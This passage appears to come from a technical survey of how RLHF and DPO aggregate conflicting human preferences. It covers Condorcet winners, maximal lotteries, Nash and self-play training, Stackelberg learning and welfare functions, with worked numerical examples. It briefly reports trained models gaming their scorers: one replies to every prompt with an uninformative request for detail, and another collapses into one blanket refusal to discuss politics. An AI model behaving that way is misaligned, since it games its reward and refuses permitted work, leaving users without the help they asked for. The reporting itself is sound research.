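The theorem requires a label for every pair. Many public datasets contain only two responses per prompt, which leaves nothing to aggregate. Xiao and colleagues instead cite OpenAI's procedure for its early instruction-following models, in which each labeller ranked four to nine responses. Nine responses make 36 pairs. But if one labeller ranks all nine consistently, the Condorcet winner of those labels is just that labeller's favourite. In the three-group population, it would be A for 55% of labellers, B for 30% and C for 15%. If different people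 in that population label different pairs, the recorded winner is more often B than A, as shown earlier.

Even the theorem's guarantees are weaker with single labels. Suppose a prompt has three labels, in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁. Fitting gives all three responses the same score, which violates unanimity because everyone who compared y₁ with y₂ preferred y₁. Xiao and colleagues regard this as unavoidable when labels can form cycles.

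A larger difficulty is that the theorem treats every prompt separately, while a language model generalises from one prompt to another. If a thousand people ask nearly the same question and each version gets one label per pair, a network that scores the versions alike has to fit all the labels together. Those labels split 55 to 45 between A and B and 85 to 15 between B and C, so the fit returns to the Borda order and favours B. Single labels find a Condorcet winner to the extent that the model treats each prompt as unlike any other, but developers train models to generalise across prompts. The theorem's proof is therefore more convincing than its use as an explanation of why RLHF works well. True majority labels survive this averaging because each one already records what most people prefer.

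### A bounded loss on the raw votes

Soft Condorcet optimization leaves the votes as they are and changes the loss. The logistic loss has no upper limit: the further the scores put a pair in the wrong order, the more that comparison adds. A bounded alternative is

σ( r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺) )

which is close to 0 when the preferred response has a much higher score, ½ when the scores are equal, and close to 1 when the order is badly wrong. If the scores are far apart, the total is roughly the number of comparisons that they get wrong.

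For a pair in which a share P prefers y to z, the average loss is P − (2P − 1) · σ(d), where d is the score of y minus that of z. When P is above one half, this loss falls as d grows. A larger minority slows the fall but cannot reverse it, whereas under the logistic loss a minority makes the loss rise once d passes a finite value. Since a Condorcet winner has a majority against every opponent, raising its score always lowers the total loss. If developers confine scores to a fixed range, the best fit puts the winner at the top of that range.

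With scores between 0 and 10, the best fit for the three groups is 10 for A, about 6 for B and 0 for C. If scores must be between 0 and 1, A and B tie at 1, because B's large majority over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. So the Condorcet winner is guaranteed to score at least as high as every other response, but it can tie with another when the range is narrow.

Unlike majority labels, this loss does not need several people to judge the same pair. One label on each of a thousand near-identical prompts is enough. The loss depends on the overall share of labels favoring each response, and a network that scores the prompts alike effectively computes that share. However, the loss is not convex, so training can get stuck. If B starts 10 points above A, the slope for that pair is almost zero and the scores hardly move. The bounded loss also pushes scores to the edges of their range, so the choice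 of range does much of what β does in ordinary DPO.

*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* uses the method to rank AI agents, not to train a policy. A policy trained this way would need its own tests, including tests of whether training gets stuck.

### When scores depend on features

The Copeland and soft Condorcet guarantees assume that each response can have any score. If scores must be linear in a few features, fitting them to pooled votes can fail to recover the majority's order, even when comparisons are spread evenly, which is enough to preserve unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for a broad class of strictly convex losses.

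The proof uses two kinds of rater, one that cares only about the first feature and one that cares only about the second. If each makes up half the population, swapping the two features leaves the loss unchanged, so the best weights treat them equally. If a few people then move from the first kind to the second, the second kind passes 50% and the majority's order follows the second feature alone. But the best weights remain close to equal, because the minimum of a convex loss on pooled votes moves continuously.

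Majority labels do switch at 50%. Xiao and colleagues report that Ge and colleagues had already studied these labels with linear scores and shown that the fit follows the majority order whenever the majorities form a consistent order that a linear score can express. Because the gaps between scores are unlimited, scaling up a score that matches this order drives the loss towards zero, which is impossible for a score that contradicts any majority label. The linear fit still lacks the other guarantees, including those on unanimity and Condorcet winners.

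One reason is that a linear score can't always single out the Condorcet winner. Put three responses at the corners of a triangle in feature space and a fourth, a compromise, at its centre. Suppose three equal groups each strongly like a different corner, dislike the other two, and prefer the compromise to the two they dislike. The compromise then beats each corner with two thirds of the vote, so it is the Condorcet winner. But a linear score gives the centre the average of the three corners' scores, so it can never rank the compromise alone in first place.

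Ge and colleagues responded with a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that the rule builds a ranking one place at a time, limited to rankings that a linear score can produce. It ranks responses with more majority wins higher and breaks ties by the sizes of their margins. The rule preserves unanimous preferences, consistent majority orders and the first choice of an outright majority, and a winning response still wins if it gains support. However, the rule cannot guarantee that a compromise at the centre of a triangle will rank first.

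*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* avoids the restriction by adding a separate correction to each response's linear score. Its linear programme requires the winner of each retained pair to outscore the loser by a fixed margin, and any solution ranks the Condorcet winner first if one exists. Each correction applies to only one response, so the guarantee covers the responses in the data but not those the model writes later. A language model can represent far more than a linear score, but it must also generalise to new text, and these theorems do not guarantee that it will do so well.

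### Training one model with a population's preferences

Of these methods, *EGGROLL-IPO* comes closest to training a shared policy directly on different people's preferences. It trains a single model using the computing power, prompts and preferences of a population. Ordinary training makes this difficult because the computers must exchange large amounts of data at every step. Evolution strategies avoid this by having each participant try out a slightly altered copy of the model and report one number for how well it did. The shared model then moves towards the alterations with the best scores. Participants can therefore score the copies according to different preferences.

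Simple aggregation leads back to Borda scores, so the proposal instead targets the maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that puts all its probability on the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also works with several evaluators but makes the Condorcet winner one end of a range. At the other end, the policy answers in proportion to the shares of the population that hold different preferences. A softmax function, which sharpens or flattens a distribution, moves the policy between the two. For the three groups, the proportional policy would answer A about 55% of the time, B 30% and C 15%, while the policy at the Condorcet end would always answer A. Developers choose the setting, so the method makes the disagreement over the target explicit but doesn't resolve it.

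### Intensity, rival majorities and permanent minorities

Groups 2 and 3 get a utility of only 0.1 from A, and B has the higher average utility. A majority vote doesn't count how much people gain or lose, so the Condorcet winner would be the same even if A endangered group 2 and only amused group 1.

Defenders of majority rule can reply that the recorded comparisons also omit how strongly people feel. If 55% choose A over B, the rest could lose a little or a great deal when A is chosen, and the Borda count only estimates the size of that loss from how many other responses people rank between the two. The estimate is good for the three groups. With different utilities behind the same rankings, the Borda count would pick B even though A had the higher average utility, as happens when group 1's scale is three times as long. This reply is a good argument against pooling, but it is much weaker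 against a developer who has separate evidence of how strongly people feel, such as ratings or interviews, because that developer could take intensity into account and would be choosing to ignore it.

*A re-interpretation of the normative foundations of majority*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions whether Condorcet's rule has a special claim to express majority rule. It argues that majority rule has several reasonable readings when there are more than two candidates. The winner could be the candidate with the best average rank (the Borda count), the best median rank (Bucklin's method) or the most first choices (plurality voting). With two candidates, all of these agree with a simple majority, so May's theorem supports them equally. In an example with candidates A, B and C, A has the best median rank and the most first choices, but B has the best average rank.

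The point about May's theorem is correct, so preferring Condorcet's rule requires a further reason. The best available one is that Condorcet's rule orders A and B using only the vote between them. Under Borda, removing C from the ballot changes the winner from B to A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) places Borda and plurality in a family of rules that give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking and can miss the Condorcet winner. If first place is worth 1 point and last place 0, A wins when second place is worth less than about 0.36 points and B wins when it is worth more. Borda sets the value of second place at 0.5 and plurality sets it at 0, but the idea of a majority doesn't determine what it should be. Independence from other options is especially important for language models, because the list of possible responses depends on which ones happened to be sampled.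 This argument holds only when a Condorcet winner exists, because in a cycle the pairwise votes contradict one another and any rule has to overrule at least one of them.

Choosing the Condorcet winner is harder to defend when the same people are always in the minority. If each prompt split people 55 to 45 at random, everyone would be on the winning side for about 55% of prompts over time. If the split always follows religion or party, the same 55% of people win on every prompt and the other 45% never do. A rule applied to one prompt at a time treats these cases alike, because the same number of people are satisfied on each prompt.

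Xiao and colleagues accept this criticism in the paper that proves the Condorcet guarantees. They write that if three people prefer one response and two prefer another, a model that gives only the majority's answer ignores the two altogether. They suggest giving the majority's answer 60% of the time and the minority's 40%. Defenders of majority rule can reply that developers should first protect minorities by excluding responses that no group should have to accept, then let the majority choose among the rest. That would rule out abuse or threats, but it would not help the members of group 2 if A is an acceptable answer that they get much less from every time they ask.

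## When no response wins every majority vote

The main objection to aiming at the Condorcet winner is that a population may not have one. Suppose everyone has a consistent ranking of three responses, and the population divides like this:

| Share of population | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

A beats B by 65% to 35%, B beats C by 75% to 25%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle. Whichever response the policy returns, at least 60% of people would have preferred the same alternative.

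DPO still produces a policy here, but the policy is hard to defend. With majority labels, the cycle gives all three responses equal scores, so DPO returns the reference policy. With pooled votes, B has the highest Borda score, 0.55 against 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference policy, pooled DPO gives B 65%, A 33% and C 2%, although 65% of people prefer A to B. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* points out that which response scores highest also depends on the pairs that raters compare. In this example, leaving out A against C puts A first, leaving out A against B puts B first, and leaving out B against C puts C first.

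No set of scores can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A. A better fitting procedure would therefore not help. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there are no ties and no cycles, some set of scores agrees with every majority.

### How often majorities form a cycle

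Three responses can be ranked in six ways. When Liu and colleagues divided a population among the six rankings at random, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. More responses give more chances for a cycle, and any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

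Their main theorems fix the number of raters at three or more and let the number of responses, n, grow. In the simplest version, each rater independently draws a ranking of all n responses, with every ranking equally likely, an assumption social choice theorists call impartial culture. The probability of at least one cycle then approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

A cycle among mediocre responses can coexist with a Condorcet winner that beats them all, so Liu and colleagues treat the winner separately. With m raters, the chance that one exists shrinks roughly in proportion to

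n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up

With three raters, the chance that some response wins every majority vote falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses halves the chance. With any even number of raters it falls as 1/n, and with a large odd number it falls almost as fast.

The same rate holds when raters tend to like some responses more than others. In the Luce model, every response has a positive weight, and each rater fills in a ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to their weights. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the chance of a Condorcet winner still falls to zero, even when a minority of the raters have arbitrary rankings.

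These results are a serious concern for a developer whose stakeholders are five named experts, but they are weak evidence about a public of millions. Under the Luce model, the chance that a random person prefers y to z is y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, so the response with the largest weight beats every other in the population as a whole. The cycles come from asking too few people. If one response has twice the weight of each rival, two thirds of the population prefer it to any given rival, but a panel of three sides with that rival 26% of the time. With enough rivals, the panel will prefer at least one of them to the best response, whereas a panel of a thousand would almost never do so with a hundred rivals.

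Real preferences also have more structure than impartial culture allows. For example, if the responses are summaries of different lengths, each person may have an ideal length and like a summary less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that they rule out cycles. If an odd number of people are ordered by ideal length, the middle person's favourite summary beats every other one. Against any shorter summary, it gets the votes of that person and everyone who wants more length, who together form a majority. The same reasoning applies against any longer summary, with the votes of everyone who wants less length.

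With three responses, preferences can be single-peaked only if there is one response that nobody ranks last. In the cycle above, every response is somebody's last choice, so the preferences are not single-peaked. The three-group population of the earlier sections meets the condition because nobody ranks B last, and A wins. Responses can be placed on a single scale by length, and perhaps roughly by position on some political questions, but two responses can differ in tone, accuracy, politics and length at once.

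The theorem also counts every response as a separate alternative, although a thousand responses to a prompt may contain only three or four different answers. Raters who care about the answer and not the wording would rank versions of the same answer next to each other, which is extremely unlikely under impartial culture. The number of answers then matters more than the number of responses, and for three answers the 6% figure is a better guide. Majority preferences may still form cycles among the wordings of one answer, but how a policy resolves those cycles matters little.

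Few papers measure how often majority votes form a cycle. Liu and colleagues cite a documented cycle in real-world data but give no rate. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* reports cycles for 57% of prompts in an experiment based on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers trained a separate scorer for each attribute, gave each scorer one vote, and compared 20 responses to each prompt, five from each of four models.

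The five voters in that experiment are criteria rather than people, and they conflict by design because the researchers counted shorter and simpler responses as better. The scorers also made many errors, agreeing with the human ratings on only 59% to 78% of held-out pairs. A set of 20 responses can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner, so the share of prompts without a winner is at most 57% and may be much lower. A third of all prompts had between one and nine cycles, and only 2.5% had a thousand or more.

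### A lottery that no response beats

Even if cycles are uncommon, a training target should give a sensible result when one occurs. A policy is a probability distribution over responses, so it does not have to choose a single one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes training the policy toward the maximal lottery, an idea that Germain Kreweras published in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed.

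The idea is easiest to see as a game. Two players each submit a response without seeing the other's. A random member of the population votes, and the loser pays the winner one point. The expected payment from z's player to y's player is the majority margin:

M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y)

In the example, A beats B by a margin of 0.30, B beats C by 0.50, and C beats A by 0.20. A player who always submits A loses 0.20 per round to an opponent who submits C, and a player who always submits B or C can be exploited in the same way. A player can avoid this by drawing responses at random.

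Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses. For the mixture not to lose on average to any single response, it needs

- against A: 0.20c − 0.30b ≥ 0
- against B: 0.30a − 0.50c ≥ 0
- against C: 0.50b − 0.20a ≥ 0

The first condition makes c at least 1.5b. The second makes a at least 5/3 of c, and so at least 2.5b. The third makes a at most 2.5b, so all three must hold with equality. Since the probabilities add up to one, A gets 50%, B 20% and C 30%.

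The lottery's expected margin against every response is zero. Against A, for instance, C gains 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 and B loses 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. Any other mixture is an average of single responses, so it cannot do better against the lottery.

A maximal lottery always exists. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a value that one player can guarantee winning and the other can hold them to. Here both players have the same options, so the value is zero, and some mixture guarantees at least zero against any alternative.

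If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always returns it. The winner has a positive margin over every other response, so any mixture that sometimes returns something else loses to it on average. In the three-group population, the lottery therefore returns A 100% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove the converse, that without ties the equilibrium is a single response only if that response is the Condorcet winner. Otherwise, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses.

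They present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when there is a cycle. In the three-group population, which has no cycle, the 45% who dislike A get nothing from the lottery. In the cycle, a group of 25% gets its first choice 30% of the time. Even in the cycle, the lottery's probabilities don't match the sizes of the groups, since B is the first choice of 35% but appears only 20% of the time.

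A lottery chosen so that nothing beats it need not give a response more probability when that response becomes more popular. Suppose 5% of the population switch from ranking B, C, A to ranking A, B, C, which moves A from last place to first and C from second place to last. The new margins are 0.40 for A over B, 0.50 for B over C and 0.10 for C over A, and the new lottery is 50% A, 10% B and 40% C. A's probability is unchanged despite its new support, while C's rises by 10 percentage points even though C lost support.

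Another drawback of randomness is that, averaged over the population, the lottery gives people their last choice 34.5% of the time, whereas a policy that always returned B would do so only 25% of the time. Defenders of the lottery can reply that 65% of people would vote to replace B with A, and that a majority would likewise vote to replace any other fixed response. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* adds axiomatic arguments, including a result that only maximal lotteries meet a probabilistic version of Arrow's conditions for fair voting. Halpern and colleagues report that adding exact copies of a response leaves the lottery unchanged, though near-duplicates can still shift it.

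### Nash learning with a penalty

A person can compute the lottery by hand for three responses, but a language model can write far too many for that, so developers train the model to approximate the lottery. Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the main method, Nash learning from human feedback, in 2023.

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a random rater prefers the first. Because it judges pairs and assigns no scores, it can represent a cycle. The policy π then plays the voting game against an opponent π′, with a penalty on each side for leaving the reference policy:

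max over π, min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a response from π wins against one from π′. Halpern and colleagues note that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Its form follows from the solution to the penalised reward problem that underlies DPO. If the opponent is fixed, each response y has a fixed chance of beating it, and that chance plays the role of the reward. At the equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, so

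π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( P(y ≻ π* | x) / β ) / Z(x)

The policy appears on both sides, which is why training has to approach it step by step. For the cycle and a uniform reference policy, solving the equation numerically gives:

| Penalty strength β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 21% | 28% |
| No penalty | 50% | 20% | 30% |

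The penalty also shifts probability away from the Condorcet winner. In the three-group population, the equilibrium at β = 0.1 gives A only 52% and B 41%, because A beats B by just 55% to 45%. At β = 0.01, A's share rises to 99%. So a developer who wants the guarantees of the maximal lottery needs a weak penalty, which gives less protection against text on which the preference model is unreliable. At any penalty strength, there is still a limit on how much average utility the equilibrium can lose compared with policies equally close to the reference.

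### One policy playing against itself

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training a single policy is enough to solve the game. The more obvious method, training two policies against each other, is often unstable and uses a lot of memory when the models are large.

Suppose two players start with the same policy and use the same update rule. The game treats them identically, so they face the same losses in the first round and make the same change. They then face the same losses in the second round, and so on. Since the two policies never differ, the second one is redundant. The resulting algorithm, self-play preference optimization (SPO), repeats four steps:

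1. The current policy writes several responses to a prompt.
2. A preference model or a human compares every pair of them.
3. Each response receives a reward equal to the share of the others that it beats.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the responses with high rewards more probable.

Rewards change as the policy changes. If the policy returns A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C has the highest reward because it beats A. If the policy shifts to 80% C, B has the highest reward. All three win exactly half their contests only when the policy returns 50% A, 20% B and 30% C, so only then do the rewards favor no response over the others.

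Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies produced during training approaches the maximal lottery, which they call the minimax winner. The guarantee requires an update rule with vanishing regret, meaning that over many rounds the average loss is no worse than that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. It doesn't cover the last policy alone, which is the one a developer would normally keep.

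### The same step as a DPO-like loss

Self-play does not require reinforcement learning. Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a variant of DPO with a squared loss, and the minimum of that loss depends on each response's chance of beating a response from the sampling model. If the sampling model is the current policy, that chance is SPO's reward. In round t, developers draw pairs of responses from the current policy π_t, have the preference model label them, and choose the next policy by minimising the IPO loss with π_t in place of π_ref and a constant λ in place of β. A larger λ makes the change in each round smaller. At the minimum, the new probability of each response y is its old probability times a factor proportional to exp( P(y ≻ π_t | x)/λ ). With λ = 0.1 and a uniform starting policy, the cycle develops as follows.

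| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| 2 | 54% | 37% | 8% |
| 3 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 8 | 28% | 1% | 72% |

The first round is ordinary IPO on pooled votes, so it favours B, the response with the highest Borda score. As B becomes common, A wins more of its contests and overtakes B. C then overtakes A in the same way. The policy cycles around the lottery without converging to it, which is why the theorem concerns the average. Smaller steps make the swings slower.

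Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, adds the penalty for distance from the reference policy. It replaces π_t in the loss with a blend of π_t and π_ref, and the pull towards π_ref, which stays fixed, damps the swings. With small enough steps, the policy settles at the penalised equilibrium, which at β = 0.1 is 44% A, 32% B and 24% C. Nash-MD, the algorithm from Munos and colleagues, also uses a blend, but as the opponent the policy is trained against.

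SPPO, by Wu, Sun and colleagues, treats each response separately. (The abbreviation also stands for self-play preference optimization, but the method is not SPO.) The preference model first estimates s(y), the chance that y beats a response from the current policy. Training then minimises the average of

( log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) − ( s(y) − ½ )/λ )²

A response that wins more than half its contests becomes more probable, and one that wins fewer becomes less probable. The ½ appears because a policy wins half its contests against itself. Subtracting it approximately replaces the normalising sum that keeps the probabilities adding up to one.

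All these methods compare new responses in every round, so developers usually need a preference model or another language model as the judge. The resulting policy represents stakeholders only as well as the judge does. If a judge trained on many people's comparisons prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the cycle may reflect a real division in the population. If the judge is a single language model, the same cycle may only reflect that model's inconsistency, which researchers have also observed.

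### Tests of self-play under cycles

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* directly tests whether a language model can learn the lottery. The prompt was a question about favourite colour, and the only possible answers were red, green and blue. The researchers invented populations, drew 2,048 comparisons from each, and used SPO and standard RLHF to train copies of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters.

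When the preferences of three equal groups formed a cycle, SPO returned each colour about 33% of the time. RLHF returned green every time, although those preferences gave no reason to favour it. This is an easy test because the lottery is uniform, so a policy that picked colours at random would also pass. A cycle with a lottery of 50%, 20% and 30% would have been a harder test.

In a second population, two people ranked the colors red, green, blue and three ranked them blue, red, green. Blue is the Condorcet winner, but red has the highest Borda score. SPO learned to return blue, and RLHF learned to return red. When the researchers removed green, RLHF switched to blue and SPO still returned blue. The lottery is less stable when majority preferences form a cycle. In the population split 40%, 35% and 25%, removing C changes the lottery's result from a mixture to A alone.

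Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks rather than language. In one experiment, they combined the preferences of several simulated subpopulations to produce cyclic preferences. SPO consistently found the minimax winner, while a method based on a reward model always converged to a deterministic policy. Both papers show that the algorithm finds its target when several stakeholders disagree, but the stakeholders were all simulated and their preferences were known exactly.

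### One policy commits and another responds

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* rejects the lottery's randomness because, the researchers argue, many applications need consistent answers. It changes the game so that the players move in turn. A policy called the Leader writes a response. A second policy, the Follower, sees the prompt and the Leader's response and tries to write one that people would prefer. The Leader tries to write a response that does as well as possible against the Follower's reply.

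Without penalties, the Follower's best replies are C to A, A to B, and B to C. The Leader therefore chooses the response with the highest worst result. This is A, which wins 40% of the vote against C, while B wins 35% against A and C wins 25% against B. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Leader chooses it, because its worst result is above 50% and every other response's worst result is below 50%.

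Penalties make the Leader random again. When both policies have β = 0.1 and uniform reference policies, the Leader returns A 57% of the time, B 32% and C 11%. The single answer the researchers want appears only as the penalty goes to zero.

They also expect training to be more stable than in Nash learning, where the policy has to improve against an opponent that keeps changing. The Follower has a fixed task for each response it sees, and its best reply does not depend on how often the Leader writes that response. One language model plays both parts. For the Follower's turn, the prompt contains the Leader's response and an instruction to improve it. A preference model compares the two responses, and training makes the winning one more probable. Training gives the Follower's part more weight so that the Follower adapts faster.

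Their other reason for preferring this method under cycles is that it can give a second answer. A model trained on a population's preferences serves one person at a time, and that person may ask for another answer. Starting from A, the Follower goes on to C and then B, so everyone sees their favourite within three answers. Three independent draws from the lottery would include a randomly chosen person's favourite only 69% of the time. But this advantage comes from avoiding repetition, and a developer could get it from the lottery too by telling the model not to repeat an answer.

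For a person who reads only the first answer, the Leader's choice is hard to justify, because the policy always returns A although 60% of people prefer C, and the same 35% get their last choice every time. The lottery at least varies which people get their last choice.

### What the Leader and Follower achieved

The main experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and the five HelpSteer2 scorers described earlier. The researchers compared their method with Nash-MD and with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that maximises the average score. At 0.5 billion parameters, the Leader and the Nash policy each beat RLOO in 61% of contests. The comparison between the Leader and the Nash policy changed with model size.

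| Share of contests won | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader against Nash policy | 50% | 38% | 36% |
| Follower against Nash policy | 59% | 51% | 49% |
| Follower against Leader | 61% | 69% | 69% |

At the two larger sizes, the Nash policy's single answer was about as good as the Follower's second attempt and clearly better than the Leader's first attempt. The researchers suggest that different weights for the two parts could narrow the gap, and the 3-billion-parameter Leader was still improving when training stopped. On present results, the method is a good way to train a model to revise answers. Asking the Nash-trained model to improve its own answers did not help, since the revisions beat the originals in only 49% of comparisons.

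Another test treated one randomly chosen scorer as the user and kept the best of several answers. For correctness, the Stackelberg model's win rate against the untrained model rose from 67% with one answer per model to 80% with five, while the Nash policy's stayed at about 62%. This supports the claim that successive revisions cover a wider range of tastes than repeated sampling does, although the test again used criteria in place of people.

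High win rates did not always mean useful answers. With equal weights for the two parts, the 1.5-billion-parameter Leader won 85% of comparisons with the original model by replying to every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more detail. Scorers that reward brevity and simplicity rate such replies highly. RLOO collapsed to answering every question with the same refusal to discuss politics.

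A larger experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences from a single 70-billion-parameter critic model rather than a population. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 acts as the judge, the length-corrected win rate rose from 9% to 35% for the Leader and 45% for the Follower, compared with 33% for a DPO model trained from the same starting point. The DPO model followed checkable instructions better, with 75% accuracy against 72% for the Leader and 62% for the Follower. These results show that the method can train a larger model, but the experiment did not test it on disagreement between stakeholders.

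## The case for maximising group welfare or protecting the worst-off group

Every target so far comes from counting votes, which don't measure how much people gain or lose. A developer who wants to account for this can instead choose a social welfare function, estimate how much each stakeholder benefits from each response, and train the policy to maximise the function.

In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) separate the statistical question of what each party wants from the normative question of how the policy should combine those wants. They give an example of the information lost by pooling preferences. Half the population gets utilities of 1, ½ and 0 from three responses, and the other half gets 0, ½ and 1. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in the pooled data, which therefore don't show that the middle response is a compromise, and the policy may by chance favour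 a response that gives half the population nothing. If the developer keeps separate records for the two halves, the worst-off rule and the Nash product both select the middle response.

### The average, the worst-off group and the Nash product

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for maximising average utility in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences between lotteries follow the axioms of expected utility, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The indifference condition implies that a lottery's value to the group depends only on its expected utility for each member. The expected utility axioms imply that a coin toss between two lotteries is worth the midpoint of their values, both to each member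 and to the group, and only a linear function preserves midpoints in this way. The theorem applies directly to a policy, because a policy is a lottery over responses. It doesn't determine the weights, but equal weights turn the sum into the average.

Shirali and colleagues take this average as the target that DPO should reach. One advantage is its stability. In their examples, DPO reverses its ranking of two responses when a third response's share of the data rises from 2% to 4%, and also when the raters become noisier. The ranking by average reward stays the same in both cases.

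The average can be high while some group gets very little, as group 3 does from B. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people who did not know their own place in society would choose principles that protect the worst position. Harsanyi had earlier imagined people who were equally ignorant of their place, but expected them to maximise average welfare. Rawls and Harsanyi disagree largely about how much risk such people should accept. The Nash product falls between maximising the average and protecting the worst-off group because it values proportional gains. Raising one group from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising another from 0.5 to 1.

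If the policy can mix responses and there is no penalty for distance from the reference policy, the best policies for the three groups are as follows.

| Rule | Best single response | Best mixture | Utility of groups 1, 2 and 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | B | B always | 0.80, 1.00, 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Nash product, counting people | B | 86% B, 14% C | 0.76, 0.93, 0.32 | 0.74 |
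| Nash product, counting groups | C | 41% B, 59% C | 0.62, 0.71, 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Worst-off group | C | 8% A, 35% B, 57% C | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 |

The mixture that maximises the lowest group utility gives all three groups equal utility. Groups 1 and 2 tie when A is 2/9 as probable as B, and groups 2 and 3 tie when C is 1.6 times as probable as B. This mixture raises the lowest utility to 0.65, compared with at most 0.5 for any single response. Maximising average utility never requires a mixture, because a mixture's average utility cannot exceed that of its best component.

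The same mixture also maximises a weighted average, with weights of 61% for group 1, 10% for group 2 and 29% for group 3. Under these weights A, B and C all score 0.65, so any mixture of them is equally good, including the one that makes the groups equally well off. Training algorithms can therefore find the policy that is best for the worst-off group by raising the weight of whichever group is doing badly, retraining, and repeating until the weights settle.

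Welfare functions can also protect permanent minorities, which a majority vote on one prompt at a time cannot. Zhong and colleagues average each party's reward over all prompts before applying the welfare function, so a party can lose on one prompt and gain on another. Suppose two groups disagree on two prompts. The first group gains 1.0 from its favourite answer to prompt 1 and 0.2 from its favourite answer to prompt 2, and the second group's gains are the reverse. Neither gains anything from the other's favourites. A rule that maximises the worst-off group's reward on each prompt separately mixes the answers so that both groups get an average of 0.17 per prompt. Applied across prompts, the same rule gives each group its favourite answer on the prompt where it gains more, and both groups average 0.5.

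### What has to be comparable

Each of these rules requires information that rankings do not contain. Averaging requires the groups' utilities to share a common unit, which is why tripling group 1's scale moved the choice from B to A. The utilities do not need a common zero point, because adding a constant to one group's utilities shifts the average of every response by the same amount.

The reverse is true of the Nash product. Lengthening one group's scale multiplies every response's product by the same factor, so the choice stays the same, but shifting the group's zero point can change it. If all of group 3's utilities were 1 point higher, the product that counts groups equally would choose B, with 0.96, over C, with 0.50. The worst-off rule needs both a common unit and a common zero. If group 3 stated its utilities on a scale five times as long, that rule would also switch from C to B.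 Zhong and colleagues report that in the standard family of welfare functions, which contains all three rules, only the Nash product is unaffected when the groups' scales change separately, and only the average is unaffected when their zero points change separately.

Preference data fix only the gaps between scores, so they don't supply a zero. They don't supply a unit either, because the gaps mix strength of feeling with consistency. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to all rewards to keep them positive, and acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy. They also mention the Nash bargaining version, which measures each party's gain from that party's own zero point. A developer could set this zero point at what the party gets from the reference policy.

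Regret measures each group's shortfall from its own best policy, so it does not require choosing a zero point for utility. In the running example, every group's best response is worth 1, so regret is 1 minus utility, and minimising the largest regret again gives the mixture of 8%, 35% and 57%. The two rules can give different results when some group does badly under every policy. If a fourth group got 0.1 from every response, the lowest utility could never exceed 0.1, and the worst-off rule would no longer distinguish between policies that gave every other group more than that. The fourth group's regret would always be zero, so minimising the largest regret would still take the other groups into account. Regret still needs a common unit, and it depends on which responses are available. Adding a response that one group loves raises that group's regret under every policy that seldom returns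 it.

Defenders of welfare functions can reply that voting also relies on comparisons between people, since counting a small loss and a large one as equal assumes something about what those losses are worth. This reply is weaker when developers have only people's comparisons between responses, because Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that when people differ, such data may not identify the optimal policy, even if the rule by which people choose is known.

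### Multi-party RLHF: a reward for each party

Zhong and colleagues assume that every comparison carries the name of the party that made it. They represent each response by d features, such as the numbers in the last layer of a pretrained model, and give party m the reward

r_m(x, y) = θ_m · φ(x, y) + C

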